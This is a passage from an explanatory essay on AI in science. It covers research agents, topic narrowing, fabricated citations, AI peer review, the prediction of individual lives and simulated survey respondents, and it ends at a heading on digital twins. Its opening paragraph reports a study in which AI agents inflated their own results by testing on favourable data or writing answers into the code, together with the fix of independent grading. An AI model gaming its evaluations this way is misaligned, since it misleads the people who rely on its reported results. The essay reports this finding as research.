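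An AI trying to improve another AI usually aims for a score, and it may find ways to raise the score without improving anything. Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which agents had to improve scientific machine-learning models. When the agents graded their own work, some inflated the results by testing on a favourable part of the data or by writing the answers into the code. The researchers then had a separate agent do the grading, using data that the others hadn't seen. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only for goals that a score can capture.

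Open-ended research is harder to score than mathematics, and agents have done worse at it, as in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. This is probably partly because an agent can use a computer to find out immediately that a proof is wrong, but may never find out that its research plan is dull.

### What would show that discovery has sped up

To tell whether AI speeds up discovery, researchers have to count later results, such as findings that an independent laboratory has reproduced or treatments that have worked in patients. Counting papers, hypotheses or candidate drugs isn't enough, because AI makes all of them easy to produce.

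A funding agency could test whether AI speeds up discovery by giving advanced models and robots to 100 of 200 applicant laboratories, chosen by lot. Three years later, an independent team would try to reproduce a sample of the main findings from both groups without knowing which laboratories had the equipment. If the laboratories with the equipment produced more findings that hold up for the same money, the tools made them more productive.

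Such an experiment would miss effects on science as a whole. If AI-written papers overwhelm reviewers, laboratories in both groups would wait longer for reviews, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the delay. AI might also lead everyone to study the same topics. Laboratories without the equipment also benefit, because they can read what the others discover.

Comparing whole fields would capture more of this, but a sudden burst of discoveries could be mistaken for a lasting change. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, according to OpenAI, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof has resolved more than 100 other open problems. Mathematicians had collected such problems over decades, and a new tool may quickly resolve the ones that suit it and then slow down. If the change is lasting, the faster pace will continue after those problems run out, and some of the new results will open up further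 work.

In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year will be slow to show whether AI speeds up discovery, because candidates that AI proposes today still have to go through trials. The US regulator has approved about 50 drugs a year for the past decade, according to Ghareeb and colleagues. The success rate of AI-proposed candidates in the first trials that measure whether a drug works would provide evidence years earlier, provided that researchers compare it with the rate for drugs that people chose for the same diseases.

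## What AI use has done to the range and quality of science

Researchers have searched published papers for signs that AI is changing science as a whole, for instance by drawing scientists towards the same topics. Some studies cover AI as a research method, which scientists have used for decades for tasks such as classifying images of tumours. Others cover the much newer use of language models to help write papers.

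### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, is the best-known study of AI as a research method. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

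The researchers trained a small language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, and the model scored an average F1 of 0.875 against their labels. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

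Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. According to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026), physicists who used AI received 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't. Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

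As a group, however, the AI papers covered a range of topics that was 4.63% narrower. To measure this, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They call this distance the knowledge extent:

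KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the group. They repeated the draw 1,000 times in each field and compared the medians. The AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The other main finding is that "engagement", which measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another, is 22% lower for AI papers. If ten papers cite an original, there can be at most 45 citations among them. If nine of those exist, engagement is 20%. Hao and colleagues interpret the lower engagement as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

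### Whether AI caused the narrowing

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". But the study compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. The 4.63% figure would be the same whether chemists gave up obscure topics for popular ones where AI works well, which would narrow science, or added AI papers to the work they were already doing, which would not.

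A language model may also rate papers that share a method as similar simply because their abstracts describe that method. A thousand papers that all used electron microscopes would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand chosen at random, but that would not show that microscopes had narrowed science.

The engagement result also has an innocent explanation. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, so they may have less reason to cite each other. For example, a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other's work.

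The career advantages are even harder to attribute to AI. Hao and colleagues classed scientists as AI users if they had published AI papers, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of counting as a user and one with five papers a 5% chance, even if AI helped neither of them. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which rules out some other explanations, but differences in ambition, funding or later collaborators could still account for it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

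The claim that AI papers cluster has better support. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, analysed 227 million works published up to 2024 and separated papers that used AI from those that only mentioned it. They too found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics and attracted more citations. Journals also retracted it more often in most fields, though not in computer science.

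But whole fields have not obviously narrowed since language models arrived. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much vocabulary randomly paired papers shared, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the overlap barely changed. Computer science was growing more uniform well before 2022 as its researchers converged on deep learning, and that trend has slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedicine seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of the apparent narrowing disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licences and author contributions. Journals had standardised their formats, which made papers on unrelated subjects look similar.

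This is a good reason to distrust any measure of topics that counts all the words in a paper. It doesn't settle the matter, because two random papers have almost nothing in common, so the average similarity between papers would change little even if a popular area became very crowded.

### What the past says about the agents of 2026

The most common AI methods in the *Nature* study included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for recognising images. Most of the AI it covers is older than the kind people now argue about. The data run to March 2025, and the early results for the language-model period fit the older pattern, but Hao and colleagues call those results preliminary. Their most useful finding for the future concerns the cause of the pattern. AI spread fastest in topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding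 priority made almost no difference. Tools that need large datasets will draw researchers to topics that have them, but an agent that proposes hypotheses from the literature or runs its own experiments might not have that effect.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested how AI agents generate research ideas. They gave the agents five related papers, let most of them search for more, and asked them to propose something new. The agent designs included versions of Co-Scientist and the AI Scientist. Across 155 research areas, the agents produced 219,655 ideas, which were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas. This held in all of the 12 broad fields except mathematics. Switching between models didn't help much, because ideas from different models were also more alike than human papers were.

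The agents mostly proposed new methods for existing questions. About 90% of the ideas used a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. It would help to know the comparable figure for human papers, since plenty of human research also applies new methods to known problems.

Four of the five were small models that anyone can download. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was the most capable, and its ideas had the narrowest spread, about 11% below that of the human papers it was compared with. However, its ideas were in areas where human papers were cited about as often as the later human work. A better model may therefore choose more promising topics but not more varied ones, though one model is weak evidence for a trend, and stronger models have since come out. None of the agents ran an experiment, so none could change direction after a surprising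 result.

### Polished prose stops being a good sign

The main evidence on language models as writing aids comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared the word patterns of the two versions to learn what AI-assisted writing looks like. They then tracked how many papers authors posted before and after their first AI-assisted one, compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

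Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology server bioRxiv, and by 60% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused these increases. Authors count as adopters only when they post a paper, so they may appear to adopt AI just as they start a productive period.

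The finding about quality matters more for peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each paper's writing by the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether a journal or conference later published it. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

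Reviewers had some reason to take careful prose as a sign of careful research, since both take effort, but AI can now produce such prose even when the research is careless. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors can no longer use writing quality as a shortcut for judging papers, they may rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the newcomers AI is supposed to help.

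### Submissions, false references and AI reviewers

The workload of the people who check papers has grown quickly. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a statement on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

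arXiv responded with a cap from 1 October. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, describes the terms: two submissions per person per month and three active at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi objects that the volunteers' time now decides how much science people can share. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. In its first month submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. One month is too short to judge the policy, but a limit on each author can't do much about growth in the number of authors.

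Language models sometimes invent a plausible title, and an author who doesn't check it will cite a paper that doesn't exist. These false references are easier to count than bad ideas. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references to real works. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models arrived. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across four archives in 2025. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published version.

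The rise in fabricated references is better established than their total number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They found that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 by early 2026, a tenfold rise. But they found only 4,046 such references in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in one biomedical archive in August 2025 alone. Zhao and colleagues may be counting some real works that are hard to trace. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who use AI cite more books and more recent papers, which databases might miss. This kind of error can be very large. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the share of fabricated references in AI survey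 papers at 17%, but a re-check of 50 surveys cut it to about 0.14%.

Since July, arXiv has threatened to suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. CERN Courier (2026) describes this as a "one-strike rule". The rule doesn't address papers that are correct but pointless.

Conferences have also begun to use AI to help review papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a major AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. AAAI also added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review.

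AI peer reviews may now be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually strong. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. Other comparisons they cite had mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than AI on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

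If King and Worthington are right, AI could clear much of the queue it has helped to create. But AI review could also narrow the range of science. They cite research in which AI reviewers failed to recognise or reward novelty, and using such a reviewer on every paper in a field would favour the kind of work the field already does.

### How AI could widen science

The best evidence that AI widens science concerns who takes part. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, output rose most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed language background from names and employers, which is crude, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI mainly makes it easier to write in a second language. More people writing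 doesn't guarantee a wider range of topics, though people in other places may well study different problems.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 the vocabulary became markedly more complex while the sentence structure became simpler. The change was greater among authors working in non-native English contexts. This shift may make abstracts harder for the public to follow.

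AI also seems to lead scientists to less familiar reading. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in 2023, Bing users opened books on arXiv at a 26% higher rate, relative to Google users, and found papers with fewer citations. Authors who adopted AI began to cite newer and slightly less-cited work. These findings are evidence against the fear that models lead everyone to the same famous papers. But *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) reports that the link between AI-assisted writing and citing across many fields was strong in 2021 and 2022, before most people had a chatbot, and has weakened since 2023. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore be due to the kind of author whose style resembles AI writing, rather than to AI use.

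Old data and findings are another source of variety. Robin reached its eye-disease candidate largely by connecting already published papers, and a model can search far more neglected results than a person can. Hao and colleagues blame this same attraction to existing data for the narrowing of research. It could widen research instead if AI users open datasets nobody has looked at in years rather than return to the few famous ones.

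Errors in published proofs are a simpler case, because an AI that can translate published mathematics into Lean, so that a computer can check it, will expose gaps that reviewers missed. Crowding also has some value for catching errors. Hao and colleagues concede that when many people work on the same problem, they are more likely to replicate each other's results.

### What to measure once AI produces new data

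If a shortage of data keeps AI out of some topics, self-driving laboratories could reverse the narrowing of research by supplying that data. But they could also draw researchers toward topics that suit robots. For example, a robot can test thousands of strains of wheat fungus in dishes, but it can't easily follow one strain through a wet summer on a farm.

The most direct test would be to list topics that had little data in 2025 and see whether their share of papers grows once automated laboratories can work on them, compared with similar topics where experiments still need people. A second test would be to count how many AI papers contain new measurements and how many reanalyse existing ones. If more AI papers contain new measurements but AI papers still cluster as tightly as before, missing data wasn't the main cause of the clustering.

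Researchers should count the topics a field covers as well as measure the average spread of its papers. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten on each of 100 topics. With AI it publishes 4,000, of which 3,000 are on just ten topics and the rest are spread over 190 others. A random sample of 1,000 papers would look much more concentrated than before, although the field now covers twice as many topics. Whether that is a loss depends on whether anyone reads the papers outside the ten most popular topics, so researchers should also count citations to those papers.

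All of this requires knowing which papers used AI and for what, and writing style is becoming a poor guide. Bekkerman and colleagues found that use of "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Some journals already require authors to explain where they used a language model. If authors also had to state whether AI chose the question, designed the experiment or only edited the English, researchers could measure the effect of each use separately.

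## How far individual lives can be predicted from data

Campaigns looking for persuadable voters and banks deciding on loans both need predictions about individuals. For more than a decade, software has been able to infer some facts about people, such as their politics, fairly well. Forecasting what will happen to them over the next few years is much harder, and studies from 2026 help to explain why.

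### Traits people already have

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook "Likes" through an app. The researchers took the volunteers' traits from profiles, photographs and questionnaires. They summarised each person's Likes in up to 100 numbers, fitted simple formulas to predict the traits from those numbers, and tested the formulas on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

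Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the formula could identify which was which 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, it scored 95% for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 93% for men from women, 88% for gay from straight men, and 82% for Christians from Muslims. Scores for relationship status and for smoking, drinking and drug use ranged from 65% to 73%. The lowest score, 60%, was for whether someone's parents had separated before they turned 21.

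Researchers call this measure the AUC, for "area under the curve", and it differs from the share of people a system classifies correctly. In the study, 4.3% of the men were gay, going by their profiles. An AUC of 88% implies that a formula could classify about 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly. Among 1,000 men, such a formula would find 34 of the 43 gay men but wrongly flag 191 straight men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight.

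For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations between predicted and actual scores ranging from 0.75 for age to 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The correlation for openness to experience, a personality trait, was 0.43, which is close to the limit set by the questionnaire, since the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50. Later work has found similar correlations. A meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, reached 0.43 for income.

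A present trait is easier to infer than a future event because it has already affected the data. Someone who has been a Republican for years has had time to like Republican pages. Stable traits also leave more evidence, and Kosinski and colleagues suggest that relationship status was harder to infer because it changes. They mention a US retailer that used shopping records to identify pregnant customers, who had already begun to buy different things. Many people who will have a child within three years have not yet changed their shopping, and some have not met the other parent.

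### Early evidence for and against

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest mentioned earlier in which complex methods barely beat a simple formula. The 160 teams had data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000, including 12,942 variables per family collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, and the organisers gave them the answers for half of the families to learn from.

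The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares a system's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened to person i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average among the people used to build the system. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

The best R² scores were 0.23 for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills, and 0.19 for school grades. For the child's perseverance, eviction, and a parent's layoff or job training, they were between 0.03 and 0.06. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means that the typical error in predicting grades was only 10% smaller than from guessing the average grade for every child.

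Part of the gap between predicting people's traits and predicting their futures comes from researchers reporting the two with different measures. The correlation of 0.43 for predicting openness from Likes corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.18, so the teams predicted grades six years ahead about as well as Likes predicted openness, but they did far worse on eviction and layoffs.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the best of the complex methods predicted only slightly better than a formula that used just the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

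This could mean that luck matters a great deal, that the surveys missed something, or that a few thousand families are too small a sample. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, a commentary published with the results, Garip thought the data might be too limited for machine learning to do well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the contest cannot show that lives are inherently unpredictable. The contest does support the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor.

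In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion with much more data. They used Danish national registers of jobs, income, addresses and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. They turned each record into a short "sentence" and each life into a sequence of sentences. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to fill in missing pieces of these sequences. They called the system life2vec.

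Life2vec's main test was to predict which adults aged 55 or under would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the older methods. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible after all.

That conclusion is too broad. A score of 0.41 still means many errors, and death is unusually easy to predict from hospital records, which often show a serious illness first. Life2vec did better for people with more health events on record. The researchers examined five people who died although the system had placed them among those at lowest risk. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Life2vec scored higher than an older kind of neural network on four personality questions, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

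### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The American and Danish studies used different data, outcomes and scores, so comparing them cannot show why one did better. A Dutch contest allowed a fairer comparison. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group also used government registers covering nearly six million.

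The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people flagged as future parents who did have a child. Recall is the share the system flagged among people who had a child.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. For 1,000 people, these rates give the following results.

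| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a child | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| Did not have a child | 79 | 771 | 850 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 867 people, only 17 more than the 850 it would get right by predicting that nobody has a child. The organisers therefore used F1, which gives no credit for correctly predicting the many easy cases of people who don't have a child.

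The same predictions could still be very useful to a company selling prams. If it sent adverts to the 175 people on the list, it would reach 96 future parents, compared with about 26 if it chose 175 people at random. The 79 wasted adverts would cost it little. Mistakes matter more when a public agency uses a risk score to decide about one family.

The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did, but it identified only 66% of those who had one. The survey's great advantage was that it recorded whether and when people wanted a child. A formula using only those answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. When the organisers removed the answers from two strong models, their scores fell substantially.

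The raw F1 scores overstate the survey's lead over the registers. In the survey, 22% of people had a child, against 15% in the registers, and a higher share makes a high F1 easier to get. Adjusting for this lowered the survey score to 0.63, with a margin of error that includes the register score. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model had the smaller squared error, so the registers' records on millions of people did not make up for the lack of a direct question about having children.

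Newer methods did not help either. Decision trees, an established technique that sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, won both parts of the contest. On the registers, a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues wrote out each person's register data as a "book of life" and trained an existing language model on these texts. The language model beat a simple demographic formula, but its predictions improved when the books included a tree-based model's forecasts, so the language model had missed some of the information in the records.

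The contest ran in 2024, so this result provides little evidence about the language models of late 2026. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on survey histories of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional methods across 18 tasks. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) found that language models predicted a worker's next job better than earlier methods did. But a model can outperform other methods and still make poor predictions, as many entries in these contests did.

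One comparison in the Dutch study makes the complex models look better than they were. Their best F1 scores were three times those of a simple formula based on facts such as age, education and existing children. But the formula scored only 0.19 on the registers, lower than the 0.26 that would have come from flagging everyone. It did so badly because it flagged only people with an estimated chance above 50%, whereas several teams chose their cut-off to raise F1.

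### Where the errors come from

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, divide the error in a prediction into four parts:

error = poor information about the person + poor measurement of the outcome + faults in the learned rule + chance

Faults in the learned rule can come from too few examples or an unsuitable method. Only the error due to chance is permanent, whereas the irreducible error described earlier also includes errors due to gaps in the data.

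An error that is irreducible with one set of data may be avoidable with another. After the Fragile Families Challenge, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed the family of a boy they call Charles for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). The winning system had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but Charles reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped him working there, and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this, so the error was irreducible in that contest. Someone with data on what Charles was doing at 15 might have predicted the low grades.

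Researchers can find out which kind of error matters most by changing one thing at a time. For instance, a learning curve shows how a system's score changes as it learns from more people. If the curve has flattened, adding more people of the same kind will not improve the score much. Sivak and colleagues ran several such checks.

| Possible cause of error | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Train on larger samples | Little gain beyond about 100,000 people in the registers or 1,000 in the survey |
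| Weak methods | Compare and combine very different models | Similar scores, and no gain from combining them |
| Missing information | Add register predictions to the survey model | F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 |
| Chance | Simulate conception and pregnancy | Highest possible F1 of about 0.86 to 0.96 |

These checks suggest that missing information was a bigger problem than sample size or method. They are not conclusive, because a learning curve can be flat for one method and still rising for another that makes better use of large samples. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which could be because the records lacked relevant information or because the models shared a weakness.

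The last row is an estimate of the predictive ceiling, the best score any method could reach. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) explains the idea by contrasting a comet with a die. Astronomers can calculate when a comet will return, but even a perfect prediction of a die roll gives only the odds of each number.

To estimate how accurately births could be predicted at best, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child mattered. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, and chance determined whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Some couples who didn't want a child had one anyway because contraception failed. The researchers then gave a prediction formula all three facts about each person. The formula still made mistakes, which could only have come from chance.

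The highest possible F1 score depends on how often contraception fails. If failures cause 1% of births, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If they cause all unplanned births in the Netherlands, about 17% of the total, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. Under these two assumptions, chance in conception and pregnancy would explain roughly a quarter to just over half of the gap between the survey model's score and a perfect score. The survey test had only 395 people, so the best model's score is imprecise, and the model may already be close to the limit if the lower ceiling is right.

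The real ceiling is probably lower, because the simulated couples never separate, change their minds or lose their jobs. It could be higher if genetic or health data explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know the true ceiling, since nobody knows what data people will be able to collect in future. The ceiling also depends on the exact question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than at the third election from now, and easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

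### Hundreds of outcomes at once

Births might be unusually hard to predict, and the six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge might have been poorly chosen. To find out, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds ...*, used data on the same American families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With so many models, some will do well by luck, so the researchers chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another.

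The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes it was zero or less, so the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Complexity also added little. The chosen model's median gain in R² over a formula using a single variable was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was 0.06.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the parent looking after the child was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to change slowly or follow from earlier measurements. For height, the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height at nine relative to other children raised it to 0.62, as good as the winning model.

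Outcomes about parents (median 0.11) were easier to predict than outcomes about teenagers (median 0.02). Scores that combined several questions were easier to predict than single answers, probably because some of the random variation cancels out, as it does in a group average. But these patterns were weak, and most kinds of outcome included both easier and harder cases.

The median of 0.03 reflects this survey's questions more than life in general. The 484 outcomes include whether the home was dark inside and how many school days a teenager ate breakfast. Predictions of interviewers' observations were especially poor, but those observations covered at most 500 families. The researchers had so far used only half of the sample (2,121 families) and standard methods instead of language models. They predicted outcomes six years ahead, while agencies often need predictions only weeks or months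 ahead, which should be easier. Still, the models were about as accurate as the winners of the original contest on the outcomes the two studies shared, so the automated modeling does not seem to have been done carelessly.

### Whether companies could do better

None of these forecasting studies used the kind of data that technology companies hold, such as searches, purchases, messages and location. Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such data. If predictions fail mainly because information is missing, companies may be able to predict much more than sociologists can.

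Some evidence supports this. *Predictive modeling with big data* tested nine uses of detailed behavioural data, from book reviews to bank transactions, and found that accuracy kept improving even as the datasets became very large, whereas the learning curves in the Dutch contest were flat. This may be because each person visits only a few of the millions of shops or web pages in such data, so a system needs data on a great many people to learn what a rare visit predicts. Matz and colleagues found that adding Facebook data to demographic details improved predictions of income.

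Extra data can also become redundant. *Predicting individual behavior with social networks* used a communications network of more than 100 million people to forecast who would visit a department store, respond to an advert or join a recreational league. Data on the behaviour of a person's contacts improved on both demographic and behavioural models, but added little where detailed records of the person's own transactions were available. Kosinski and colleagues found that each additional Like improved predictions less than the one before.

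These studies cover present traits or fairly ordinary consumer behaviour. They don't test whether company data can forecast a birth, an eviction or a layoff years ahead. A company could have known that Charles was playing games in the basement once he had started, but not when he was nine. Finding out then is early enough for many commercial purposes, because an advertiser can update its predictions every day.

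Chatbot companies may have a more important advantage, because users tell them about their plans. In the Dutch survey, answers about wanting children predicted better than most of the models built from hundreds of other questions. A company with access to such conversations, or one that used them to build digital twins, might get similar information without a survey.

Researchers could test this with the Dutch contest, because its organisers designed the task to be repeated with new data. If volunteers added their search, purchase or chatbot histories to the survey, researchers could compare predictions for the same people with and without those histories. A rise in F1 from 0.76 to well above 0.8 would show that companies hold important information that surveys miss. If the score barely changed, the remaining errors would be more likely to come from events that had not happened yet.

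## Whether language models can stand in for people

Several companies now sell simulated survey respondents, which are language models that answer as a certain kind of person or as one real individual. Researchers use them to try out questionnaires and experiments before paying real participants. Predicting survey answers should be easier than forecasting births or evictions, since the answers mostly concern the present.

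### How researchers build a simulated respondent

The cheapest method is a demographic prompt, in which a researcher tells the model to answer a survey question as, say, a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who finished high school and leans Republican. Doing this with the profiles of 1,000 people produces a "silicon sample". The model simulates two women with the same profile in essentially the same way, even if their opinions differ.

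To build a digital twin, the researcher puts much more information about one person in the prompt, such as a long interview or answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on real people's answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 1,052 US adults. A 2026 revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each participant about their life and views for about two hours. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The simulation had to predict each person's survey answers without access to them.

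### Scoring against people's own consistency

When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers only 79.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by this retest figure. The best prompted simulation matched 72.8% of answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5). Later papers often cite the 85% that interview-based simulations reached in the first version of the study.

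Normalised scores can make predictions seem better than they are. Predicting, without a model, that everyone would give the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, which normalises to 75%. The last column below shows how far each method gets from that baseline towards the retest figure.

| Information used | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
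| Most common answer, no model | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

The demographic prompt barely improved on the baseline, while the interviews and earlier answers helped a great deal. The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. Decision trees that had this advantage and used survey answers and demographics scored 72.6%, about the same as the best prompted simulation.

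A system's accuracy can exceed the retest figure, which is how often people repeat their own answers. Someone who would say yes on 80% of occasions gives the same answer twice 68% of the time, but a system that always predicts yes for her is right 80% of the time.

Part of the simulations' success came from finding answers that people had already given. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. In the money games, where participants had to act on their preferences, none of the prompted simulations predicted choices more closely than the group average did.

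Several of the researchers co-founded or own part of Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins facing new questions

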